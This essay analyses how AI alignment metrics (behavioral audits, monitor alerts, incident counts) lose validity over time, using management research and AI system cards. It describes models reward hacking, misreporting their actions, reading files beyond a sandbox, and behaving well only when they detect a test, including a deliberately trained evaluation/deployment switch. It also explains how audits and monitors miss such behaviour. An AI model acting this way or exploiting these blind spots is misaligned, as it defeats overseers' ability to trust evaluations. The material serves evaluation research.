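# How trusted alignment metrics lose validity inside organizations over time

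## Alignment metrics and their validity

An alignment metric is a number that an AI company uses to judge whether a model behaves as the company intends. Examples include the share of test runs in which a model deceives its user and the number of alerts from software that monitors the model at work. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI collect many of these metrics for each new model. Staff and managers consult them when deciding whether to train the model further, use it inside the company or release it. The metrics they consult make up the company's internal dashboard.

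Public agencies and businesses have managed by numbers for far longer than AI developers have. Researchers found that an indicator that works well at first often stops separating good performers from bad ones after some time in use. Marshall Meyer, a scholar of organizations, called this "running down." Whether the same will happen to AI safety scores depends first on what they measure.

Outsiders see alignment metrics mainly in system cards and risk reports. The description accompanying Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines a system card as a technical report on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys an AI system. A risk report assesses how much risk of catastrophe a company's models pose. According to the essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three such threats: misaligned behavior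 in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

### What the companies count

The simplest alignment metric is the rate of bad behavior on a fixed set of tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test of coding agents with 61 malicious requests, such as help with writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones. Anthropic ran each request ten times and reported the percentage of malicious requests that the model refused. Other fixed tests give the model a chance to misbehave without being asked to. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave the model the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the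 work would alter the model itself, and whether a human took part.

Other metrics come from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is called the reward, and reward hacking means earning it without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding a file with the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often automated classifiers flagged such behavior in training. One classifier flags attempts in which the model's final report contradicts what it did, but Anthropic built it to catch only clear-cut cases, so its rate probably understates how often this happens. Monitors can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action.

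Anthropic also monitors its internal use of models and reports the results as a share of completions (single stretches of model output). These shares depend heavily on coverage. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists two monitors that sample internal traffic at different rates. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Alerts could rise after such a change simply because more activity is monitored. The results also depend on the unit being counted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a move to monitoring whole trajectories, because a series of steps can each look acceptable and still add up to something nobody would approve. A monitor that checks one step at a time may raise no alert in such a case.

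Incident counts are the least standardized of the four types. An incident is counted only if somebody notices it, judges it serious enough and writes it up. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, a partner found that the model had read files beyond its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment where it was supposed to work. The partner then searched its older runs and found that an earlier model had done the same thing on the same test. The partner called the case borderline, and Anthropic rated the severity low. Anthropic has set criteria for which incidents it reports and when, and changing those criteria would change the count even if the models stayed the same.

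### One score from scenario to release

In an automated behavioral audit, one AI model puts another through many scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's audit has several dozen dimensions, including reckless tool use, which covers consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and could have side effects that are hard to reverse. The process of using this metric in a release decision has six stages, and a problem at any of them can make the score misrepresent the model's behavior.

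Anthropic's September audit began with about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. A made-up example is a user who asks for more free space on a shared machine where some of the largest files belong to a colleague. Anthropic picks situations it considers revealing or dangerous rather than sampling ordinary work, and accepts that they may not unfold as real ones would. It also names gaps in coverage: very long sessions, work alongside other models, languages other than English, subtle effects after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), and tasks that the model cannot complete without breaking out of its sandbox. The audit could easily miss recklessness that appears mainly after many hours of work. Real sessions from inside the company would make the audit more realistic, but Anthropic uses them sparingly. Too many could tie the audit to one situation,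 and a newer model would have written something different from the older model's transcript.

An investigator model then turns the description into a session. It writes the target model's standing instructions, plays the user, and either invents tool results or connects the target to real tools on an isolated computer. Two investigators cover the conversation scenarios, which brings the total to about 4,100 sessions per model. The main threat to validity here is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness may appear in the model's output or only in its internal activity. An unrealistic sandbox can reveal the test, and the model may then leave the colleague's files alone because it suspects it is being tested.

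Souly and colleagues attribute a model's suspicion that it is being tested partly to the environment, such as a tool result that looks fake, and partly to the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the suspicion that comes from the environment. They argue that suspicion caused by the task does less damage if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there and the test would still represent its behavior. For many of the gravest risks, however, companies do not yet give models the relevant tasks in real use.

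The investigator can also rewind a session and try another approach, which creates several branches. Suppose a model deletes the files in the first of three branches and behaves well in the other two. Souly and colleagues, whose test setup also allows rewinding, report three figures for such a case: whether the model misbehaved in the last branch (no), whether it misbehaved in any branch (yes), and the average over branches (one third). All three are correct, but a company that switched from one to another would see its reported rate jump.

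The judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10. This score can be wrong in either direction. When Souly and colleagues used a model to grade transcripts for sabotage, human reviewers checked a subset of the flagged cases and found only false alarms. The team had trouble tuning the grader because it had no confirmed sabotage to learn from. The opposite error, missing bad behavior, is harder to notice. In September, Claude Mythos 5 served as both an investigator and the judge in the audit of its own successor. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects to this kind of arrangement in an earlier audit because models from one family may agree as a result of shared assumptions. The judge can also change between audits. An older Claude model judged the June audit, and Anthropic warned that a new grader for its test of coding agents might make results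 look slightly different from those in past system cards.

The audit then averages the scores across scenarios, so the result depends heavily on the mix of scenarios as well as on the model's behavior. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a chat about personal finance also receives a score for harmful sexual content. If a tenth of the scenarios give the model a chance to act recklessly, and it scores 5 on those and 1 on the rest, its average is 1.4. If the share of such scenarios doubles, the average rises to 1.8, though the model has not changed. The scenario list grew from about 1,450 to about 2,100 between June and September. For this reason, Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, and it runs older models through the same audit as the new one.

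An average also hides rare events. If one session out of 4,100 gets the worst score and the rest get the best score of 1, the mean rises only to about 1.002. Testing may also miss a rare behavior entirely, since one that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in 4,100. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limit of behavioral testing.

The averages then go into a chart, as bars with 95% confidence intervals next to those of earlier models. The intervals express the uncertainty from running a limited number of sessions. A flaw in the scenarios or in the judge would shift a whole bar without widening its interval. Many of the charts also end the vertical axis well below 10, which makes small differences easier to see and to overrate. Written summaries of the results can also mislead. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5 as "our most aligned model to date"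 on the audit, which becomes a much larger claim if a reader drops "on the audit". Summaries can also contain plain errors. Two weeks after the June card appeared, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section had "very low".

At the final stage, when the decision is made, a few words have to summarize reckless tool use together with other audit scores, monitor alerts, outside tests and studies of the model's internal activity. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". The product that reaches the public may also differ from the model in the chart. Most of the September alignment tests examined the model underlying Fable 5.1, but the public product routes some cybersecurity and biology requests to older models, so the main audit score describes only one of the models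 that customers use.

### What validity means

The validity of an alignment metric is the degree to which its score reflects the behavior it is meant to measure when customers and the company's own staff use the model. Souly and colleagues call the inference from test to deployment external validity, and they treat evaluation awareness as a threat to it. Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, makes the broader claim that some failures appear only under the full range of real use, however much testing came before. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after staff saw behavior that its tests had not captured.

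A metric can be consistent without being valid, as when an audit returns the same average every time but also misses the same behavior every time. Validity also depends on how people use the score. The audit may be quite good evidence that one model is less reckless than another. But people deciding whether to release the new model need to know whether it is safe enough, and a ranking cannot show that, because even the better of two models may be too reckless to release.

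### Three faults

An alignment test is valid if, across models, scores on the test vary with how often the models misbehave in real use. A metric can fail to track behavior in this way for three reasons, which are easy to confuse from the outside.

Some metrics lack validity from the start because of how the test was designed, not because of changes over time. The clearest published example concerns a capability rather than alignment. Anthropic's upper threshold for harmful manipulation depends partly on effects on people, such as whether someone comes to trust the model or keeps a changed belief. Its test of influence campaigns used simulated targets played by Claude, so it could show how the model behaves in a persuasive role but could not measure any effect on people.

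Saturation is the state in which top models score so alike on a test that the spread of *s* is almost zero and the test no longer ranks them. The influence test also had this fault. Out of 32 possible points, the September model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 in the two scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the test no longer clearly separated capability levels near the threshold, and called the result inconclusive. A saturated score may still be accurate. In June Anthropic was still reporting a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, although its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The models may really have become that hard to fool with those attacks, but the benchmark could no longer help much in determining which was hardest to fool.

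The third fault is that the link between *s* and *b* has weakened since people adopted the measure, even though scores still vary and may still improve. Something close to this happened to one of Anthropic's checks on its training tasks. Before using computer tasks in reinforcement learning, the company had models search them for loopholes. A clean result was informative as long as the model in training was no better at finding loopholes than the models that had done the search. Later models were better, and some tasks that had passed the check rewarded them for guessing passwords. The clean results stayed on file but had become less informative. The example is imperfect because Anthropic gives a second cause, which is that it had improved its checking procedure without rechecking the older tasks.

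Saturation and a weakening link both reduce a test's validity over time, whereas some tests were never valid. A poor match between *s* and *b* in a single year's data is consistent with either history, and only a record of both quantities since adoption can distinguish them. A saturated test will usually show a poor match too, because the small differences that remain between models are mostly noise, so it makes sense to check the spread of scores before drawing any conclusion about the link.

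Older research on organizations contains long records of measures losing validity and describes the processes behind the decay, but how much of it applies to alignment metrics is uncertain. The people in those studies knew the measure and had a stake in it. A language model may detect that it is being tested, and training can raise its score directly without anyone intending to game the test. New models also replace old ones within months, so a test may lose as much validity in a year as a hospital indicator did in a decade. However, an AI company can run last year's model through this year's test to see how much of a change in the score comes from the test, which a hospital cannot do with last year's patients.

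## Four processes by which a measure loses information

In 1994, Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described a "performance paradox", in which organizations stay in control without ever settling what performance is. They had noticed that firms kept adding performance measures, that most of these measures correlated weakly with one another, and that the favorite kept changing. Companies mainly pursued market share in the late 1960s, earnings per share in the mid-1970s and return on equity in the early 1980s, and later turned to cash flow and share price. Meyer and Gupta argued that managers can use a measure to tell good performers from bad only if its values vary, and that this variation shrinks with use. Managers then look for a measure that still varies, usually one only weakly related to the old one.

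*The running down of performance measures* (Meyer, 2003) argues that people generally improve whatever their managers measure, sometimes without improving the performance the managers want. Differences in measured performance usually shrink whether or not the underlying performance improves. Real improvement is hard to distinguish from improvement in the measure alone because the performance a firm cares about lies in the future. An AI company has the same problem when it tries to predict how a model will behave in a situation that has not yet arisen.

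Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, applied the theory to government agencies and changed the definition of the paradox. They define it as a weak correlation between indicators and performance itself, whereas Meyer and Gupta had compared measures with other measures. Their definition is closer to what people worry about but harder to test, because somebody has to observe performance independently of the indicator, which they concede is generally very difficult. They also point out that indicators can err in either direction. Hospital waiting lists overstated performance, and the share of crimes solved by the Dutch police understated it.

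An unintended paradox arises without anybody trying to mislead. Van Thiel and Leeuw expect it where an agency has to report very little, where its goals are vague or contradictory, where the goals are hard to quantify (national safety, for example), and where superiors press so hard on the indicators that staff attend to little else. A deliberate paradox arises when an agency hides poor results, for instance by reporting only on its most efficient branches, or obstructs an audit that it takes as a sign of distrust. It also requires the conditions for an unintended paradox, since an agency can exploit a gap between indicator and performance only if one exists. Public agencies have unusual freedom to exploit such a gap because they rarely go bankrupt, often have no competitor to compare them with, and know more about their own work than the ministry does.

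The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. Job-placement offices exist to help people who have trouble finding work, but governments judge them by the number of people they place, so an office scores better by skipping difficult clients. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe this first as an unintended result of the indicator and later as a way for agencies to look more successful than they are. Both descriptions fit, because the government did not intend offices to skip these clients, but an office may have done so deliberately.

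Several of these conditions hold at AI companies. "Behaves as intended" is a vague goal, the companies write many of their own tests, and they know more about their models than outsiders do. But they also have competitors and can fail, and they change their tests more often than most ministries change their indicators. Van Thiel and Leeuw use cases to illustrate the theory, not to test it, and they end by asking other academics to test it. Their conditions are therefore best treated as hypotheses.

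Meyer and Gupta identified four processes by which measures run down: positive learning, perverse learning, selection and suppression. They also allowed that outside events can work in the opposite direction. Turbulence in commercial banking, for example, kept banks from learning or selecting based on past conditions, so their measures ran down less. A new training method or a new kind of task might have the same effect on an alignment metric.

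### Positive learning

Positive learning is real improvement that leaves almost everyone near the top of the scale, so that the measure becomes saturated.

Suppose that a model's score *M* is the sum of its true behavior *T* and an unrelated error *e*, with standard deviations σ_T and σ_e. The correlation between score and behavior is then σ_T/√(σ_T² + σ_e²). If σ_T is 1 and σ_e is 0.75, the correlation is 0.8. If the worse models then improve until σ_T is 0.3, with the error unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.3/√(0.09 + 0.5625), or about 0.37. If *T* and *e* are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the better-behaved one about 80% of the time before the improvement and about 62% of the time afterward.

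The spread of the scores shrinks much less, from 1.25 to 0.81, because the error is still there. Staff looking at the dashboard would still see some models score higher than others, but true behavior would account for only about 14% of the variance in scores, down from 64%.

This calculation assumes that the error stays the same size. If the error came entirely from running a limited number of sessions, rather than from flaws in the scenarios or the judge, running four times as many would halve it and bring the correlation back up to 0.62. With rates of misbehavior, the sampling error also shrinks as the behavior becomes rare, but more slowly than the difference between models. In 1,000 runs, two models that misbehave 10% and 20% of the time will produce about 100 and 200 bad runs. Two models that misbehave 0.1% and 0.2% of the time will produce about one and two, and chance could easily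 reverse their order.

If the models have really improved, the company's records should also show the improvement on an unfamiliar test. This test should have new scenarios and preferably a different judge, and the company should not have used it in training or tuning. Newer models should beat older ones by about as much on it as on the familiar test, and the newer models' scores should again be close together. Monitor alerts from real use should also fall, provided that monitoring coverage has stayed the same. A wide gap between old and new models on the familiar test is not enough evidence, since perverse learning would produce the same gap.

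### Perverse learning

Perverse learning means learning what the measure covers and raising the score without improving the performance it is meant to measure. Economists have studied it mainly through contracts between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that pay based on something other than the principal's objective will generally give the agent imperfect incentives, even if the agent does not mind risk.

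*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a standard example, bonuses for teachers. A school can measure basic skills with standardized tests but cannot measure curiosity or creative thinking. Teachers have limited attention, so a bonus for test scores draws attention away from everything else. For some jobs, the best contract therefore contains no bonus. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous. If the job is worthless unless the contractor takes some care, and any bonus for speed would draw all the contractor's attention to speed, a fixed wage is better. This result depends on the paper's explicit assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay.

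*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a simpler version that allows exact calculation, and points to richer ones by Feltham and Xie (1994) and Baker (2000). The agent can put effort into two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The vector *f* = (*f*₁, *f*₂) gives the value of each action to the principal, and *g* = (*g*₁, *g*₂) gives its effect on the score. The total value is *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the score is *g*·*a*. The agent receives *b* times the score, where *b* is the bonus rate, and bears a cost of half the sum of the squared efforts. The agent does best by raising each effort until its extra cost equals its extra reward, which gives *a* = *bg*. This formula does not include *f*, the value of the actions to the principal.

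Suppose the first action is taking care with other people's files and the second is a trick that only impresses the grader, such as writing a reassuring summary. Then *f* = (1, 0). At first the trick raises the score as much as care does, so *g* = (1, 1). When agents find a better trick, *g* becomes (1, 2).

| Situation | Bonus rate | Real care | Trick | Score | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
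| Original trick | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Better trick, same bonus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Better trick, bonus reset | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the better trick, the score rises to two and a half times its old level while the value stays at 0.5. The extra effort is wasted, and the arrangement now costs more than it produces. A manager who saw only the scores would think the bonus was working very well. The last row uses the best bonus rate for the new situation, which is *f*·*g* divided by the squared length of *g*. The score is back at 1, but the value is less than half its original level.

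Gibbons's model has no time in it, so the change in *g* turns it into a model of learning. It also describes a single agent. If only some agents have found the better trick, they will score 2.5 and the others will score 1, although their work is equally valuable. Scores may therefore spread out while agents are learning a trick and converge only once everybody knows it, so a wide spread does not prove that a measure is healthy.

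A strong correlation between two measures can also mislead. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's later work, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price. The two may correlate strongly because the business cycle moves both, yet paying managers for earnings can still lead them to neglect the long run. Gibbons concludes that a measure is good if it induces valuable actions. Two alignment tests might agree across a company's past models because more capable models do better on both, but that agreement would be little help in predicting what happens once the company trains on one of them.

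A paid employee knows the contract and decides how to respond to it. A language model in training needs no knowledge of its grader, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, including a trick that turned up by accident. The bonus rate corresponds roughly to the weight of the score in training, and the cost of effort to how hard it is for training to find and strengthen a behavior. Unlike an employee, who can drop a trick when the bonus ends, a model keeps it until further training removes it. Tasks may also not compete in a model as they do for an employee's attention. Training on one behavior may harm, improve or not affect another, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that unmeasured work will suffer may not carry over.

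In AI development, the counterpart of the fixed wage is to consult a metric but keep it out of training. This gives only partial protection, because the company may still use the metric to choose among candidate models, and the employees who build the models still have career incentives to raise the score.

If this process is at work, an unfamiliar test should show no matching gain. On a test where neither trick works, the agent in the first two rows of the table would score 0.5 both times. If the agent's real care had declined between the two tests, its score would fall.

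Training logs may give an earlier warning. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which deals with legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the training reward and a truer reward over a moving window. The correlation should be near 1 for a healthy reward and drift toward zero or below as the model exploits the reward. But positive learning can also lower the correlation, as the fall from 0.8 to 0.37 showed. The paper's second diagnostic avoids this problem by comparing how much each reward has risen since training began, using the first tenth of training to put the two on a common scale. It assumes that the rewards moved together during that period, so it would miss a trick the model learned before training. Both diagnostics also require the true reward for at least some outputs, which is the hardest number to get for alignment.

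### Selection

Selection narrows the differences in scores by removing or replacing poor performers, so the score becomes less informative even if nobody learns anything. AI companies do this whenever they train several versions of a model and keep the best.

Suppose a company picks the highest scorer of ten candidates, and each score is the sum of true quality and random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's score will be 2.18 above the mean of all candidates, but its true quality will be only 1.09 above it. The score overstates the winner's advantage twofold because the winner was probably both good and lucky. Choosing by score is still worthwhile, since choosing by true quality directly would gain only 1.54 on average.

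More candidates make the overstatement larger in absolute terms. For the best of 100, the average score is 3.55 and the average quality is 1.77. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows that in this kind of model, the real share of the gain equals the squared correlation between score and quality, however hard one selects. Here the correlation is 0.71, so half the gain is real. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest version of the problem to beat, because one can discount the score. Doing so requires knowing how much of the score is noise, which a company can estimate only by testing the same models more than once on different material.

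Selection also makes the score a weaker measure of quality among the survivors. If a company keeps the better-scoring half of a large group, the correlation between their existing scores and their true quality falls from 0.71 to 0.52. Retesting them on new scenarios with fresh errors would raise it to 0.64. It would not return to 0.71 because many of the poor performers that made the test informative are gone.

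These figures assume that very large errors are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of strong optimization depends on how often the measure departs very far from the goal. Suppose a judge model gives one answer in a thousand a score far above anything that good behavior can earn. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten answers will rarely get one of these errors, but someone who picks from 100,000 almost certainly will. If the wrongly scored answers are of average quality, the extra selection achieves nothing, and if they tend to be bad, it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these outcomes the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law.

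The candidates in the example are also independent, whereas versions saved from the same training run resemble each other. These versions differ less in true quality, so choosing the best one gains less, and they share many of their errors. An error that raises every version's score equally does not affect which one is chosen, but it still makes the chosen one look better than it is.

If selection inflated the chosen model's score, that score should drop when the company retests the model on new scenarios. In the example, it would fall from 2.18 to 1.09 on average, while the nine rejected models would rise slightly, from 0.24 below the mean to 0.12 below it. With perverse learning, the scores of all candidates trained on the same flawed reward would tend to drop, including those of the rejected ones. To make this comparison, a company has to keep the candidates it did not release and record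 how many it tried.

### Suppression

In suppression, people ignore, hide or average away differences before they reach the decision-maker, though the differences persist in the behavior and usually in the underlying data. Meyer and Gupta's example was New York City, where test results varied greatly between schools and some administrators wanted a reporting system that would have made the schools harder to tell apart.

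An average can also hide information without anyone intending it. Suppose a company tests two models on ten kinds of task in equal numbers. The first misbehaves in 2% of sessions of every kind, while the second misbehaves in 20% of sessions of one kind, those that involve shared files, and never in the rest. Both average 2%. A customer who uses the models only to manage shared files would see misbehavior ten times as often with the second model, and this could continue for many releases while the average on the dashboard stayed the same.

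A pass mark removes more information. If the limit is 5%, models that misbehave 0.5% and 4.5% of the time both pass, although one misbehaves nine times as often as the other. Once every model passes, the dashboard shows the same result for all of them. A pass mark may be justified, since managers cannot read thousands of scores before each decision, but it does harm when they treat all passing models as equally safe.

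Suppression is the easiest of the four processes to detect because it leaves the original measurement intact. A difference appears in the transcripts or in the scores for individual scenarios but is missing from the summary. Someone with access to the raw data can recalculate the results by type of task without running new tests, but this evidence is lost if the company has kept only the averages.

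### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

People often sum up this subject as Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy and observed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once the authorities relied on them for control. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a regularity in monetary data reflects how banks and borrowers behave under existing policy, and a new policy can change how they behave. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

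*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks and names three ways optimization weakens them: training on data that includes the test items, tuning toward raters' preferences, and selective reporting. The first two can lead to perverse learning. Selective reporting is closer to suppression, since it can mislead readers even if the test still works.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight a number carries in governments' social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. This claim is stronger than Goodhart's because it includes damage to the work itself. A school that teaches only what is on the test, for example, ends up with a misleading score and worse teaching.

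Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms. In their basic setup, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold. They call the variant *regressional* when selecting for the metric also selects for noise, as in the choice among ten candidates, and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

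The *extremal* variant occurs when selection favors cases so far outside the usual range that the measure no longer tracks its target as it did before. A wind gauge may work well in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit. Similarly, a judge that is reliable on short transcripts might be less reliable on sessions lasting many hours. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt, and data from ordinary cases may give no warning of it.

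In the *causal* variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two student tests whose results correlate partly because some students are generally good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, this skill varies less and the correlation falls, though the students may be no worse off. This is mathematically similar to positive learning. A teacher who changes the grades also breaks the link, but without improving anything.

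In the *adversarial* variant, an agent with goals of its own exploits a metric that it knows the regulator will use, or responds to an incentive in a way the regulator did not foresee. The usual example is the possibly invented story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm them. Most perverse learning by people belongs here. A trained model's perverse learning belongs here only if the model pursues goals of its own, and a trick learned by accident fits the causal variant better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left the adversarial variant out of its experiments because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the measure, and warned that its results might not hold for models that are.

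*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that some proxies remain useful under pressure and that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance. It recommends checking a proxy under the same pressures it will face in use. A metric that worked while nobody was training on it therefore still needs to be tested under training.

### When a model can recognize the test

An unfamiliar test should show which kind of learning has occurred. This method fails if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, because the good result would then look like positive learning.

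*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this problem under three assumptions: evaluators see behavior in only a finite set of situations, a model's behavior can depend on cues associated with testing, and two possible models act identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Both models are then equally likely to produce any given test transcript, so any score calculated from the transcripts has the same distribution for both. No analysis of the results can distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test, and more testing of the same kind does not help.

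The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which is close to the conclusion itself. It shows that a model can do well on tests and behave badly elsewhere, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. A model can also satisfy the assumptions without any intention to deceive, for example if it has come to rely on some feature of the test environment.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the result with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in testing, but only half the time in real use. One version of the agent avoids lava whether or not the guardrails are there. Another takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, not a meaningful difference. In real use, the first failed 0.024%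 of the time and the second about 48%.

A second demonstration used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it to answer "refuse" when its instructions indicated an evaluation and "comply" when they indicated deployment. On new prompts with the original instructions, it always gave the intended answer. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, it gave the intended answer in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two-thirds of its outputs contained neither answer. This switch was therefore crude, and a tester who varied the wording would have noticed at once that something was odd. But the tester would hardly have seen the behavior trained for deployment, since the model answered "comply" only once in those 2,880 cases. Santos-Grueiro built the switch on purpose, so the demonstration proves that such a model can exist but is not evidence that one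 would arise by itself.

More encouragingly, the paper also shows that the difference between a model's behavior in testing and in use is limited by how much its cues reveal about which of the two it is in. If tests and real use are equally common and a model can guess correctly 60% of the time, the probability of any given action can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. Realistic tests therefore limit what a model can hide. But to bring the limit down to one point, tests would have to be so realistic that the model could guess correctly no more than 50.5% of the time, and even one point would be a lot for many serious kinds of misbehavior.

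In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) asks how many tests are needed when a trigger for bad behavior is rare in testing but common in use. If the trigger appears in one in 10,000 random test sessions, an evaluator needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of encountering it. Suppose the trigger also appears in half of real sessions and always causes misbehavior, and that a model is equally likely to be safe or to have the trigger. Any estimate of the misbehavior rate in real use based on 4,100 random test sessions, the number in Anthropic's September audit, will then be off by at least 8 percentage points on average.

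Evaluators who choose their questions freely, as automated audits do, face a much weaker limit. The minimum error that Srivastava can prove for them is tiny when the trigger is rare in testing. The strong limit returns only if the trigger works like a password that no practical search could find. Srivastava also shows that evaluators can estimate the risk to any desired accuracy if they can examine the model's internal activity with a probe, a tool that detects the trigger state more often than chance. But evaluators with a probe are also allowed to sample from real use, and the others are not, so part of their advantage comes from those samples.

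## Long records of scores in baseball, hospitals, nuclear plants and AI benchmarks

Positive learning, perverse learning and selection should all narrow the spread of scores as a measure ages. Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, looked for this narrowing in records of baseball players, hospitals, nuclear plants and money market funds. The records cover quite different things, and narrowing is better evidence in some than in others.

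### Baseball, hospitals and money market funds

A baseball player's batting average is hits divided by official at-bats. Meyer tracked its standard deviation by year, and how far the top and bottom tenth of major league players were from the mean. Nobody has hit .400 over a full season in the American or National League since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould attributed this to a rise in the general standard of play. Very weak hitters lost their places, and the best came up against the limits of human ability. Pitchers and fielders also improved, so the average stayed near .260 while the spread around it shrank.

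Batting averages are hard to fake, so baseball is good evidence that the scores on a measure can move closer together without any gaming. It also shows that the average score can stay flat while players improve, if their opponents are improving too. An AI company would face this second problem if it kept upgrading the investigator model in its automated audits.

For hospitals, Meyer compared the yearly averages of voluntary (nonprofit), for-profit and government hospitals on length of stay, cost per inpatient day and occupancy. This is weaker evidence about spread, because the averages for three types of owner can converge while individual hospitals become less alike. The indicators also affect one another. Suppose the first two days of a six-day stay cost $2,000 each and the next four cost $500 each. The full stay costs $6,000, or $1,000 a day. If the hospital sends the patient home after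 four days, the total falls to $5,000, but the cost per day rises to $1,250 and occupancy falls because the bed is empty for two more days. Length of stay has improved, while the other two indicators have worsened. None of the three measures what is needed to judge whether the earlier discharge was good for the patient, such as whether the patient soon had to come back.

Money market funds invest in short-term debt. Meyer tracked the standard deviation of their yields across all funds and within two types, prime corporate and high-yield. The separate series help because the overall spread can shrink simply when one type of fund becomes rarer. Selection is a plausible cause of convergence here, since investors can easily leave a fund that pays less than its rivals.

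A measure can also vary widely without being useful. Past returns differed from one mutual fund to another, but Meyer points out that for two decades they had been a very poor guide to future returns, even though promoters advertise them.

### Nuclear safety indicators

The nuclear records are the most similar to an AI company's internal dashboard because they count uncommon safety events in a dangerous industry. Meyer compared the ten best and ten worst US plants on two indicators, scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) and safety-system actuations (start-ups of emergency equipment, such as the pumps that force cooling water into the core).

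A narrowing gap between the best and worst plants may mean only that scrams have become rarer. If 100 identical plants average five scrams a year each, occurring at random, then in a typical year the ten luckiest will average about 1.5 and the ten unluckiest about 9.2. If every plant improves to an average of 0.5, the ten luckiest will have none and the ten unluckiest about 2.1. The gap shrinks from 7.7 to 2.1, although the plants are equally safe in both years. Finding out whether some plants really are worse requires checking whether the same ones stay at the bottom year after year.

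The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept only one of the two indicators. Its *3Q/2008 ROP Performance Indicators Summary* lists unplanned scrams, scrams with complications, failures of safety systems and an index for each of five kinds of backup equipment, but no safety-system actuations. Plants report the data every quarter, and NRC inspectors verify it. In December 2025 the NRC was still using scrams, measured as a rate per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or about 80% of a year. A plant with one scram in 3,500 hours scores 2, so it doesn't look safer just because it ran less. AI companies need a similar correction when the coverage of their monitoring changes.

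The NRC has also changed how it turns such information into ratings. In the 1970s it graded plants A, B or C. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, points out in *Reactor Oversight Process* that C meant "acceptable", so even the worst plant in the country could not get a failing grade. Since 2000 the NRC has combined the indicators with its own inspection findings to place each reactor in one of five columns, with the best performers in the first.

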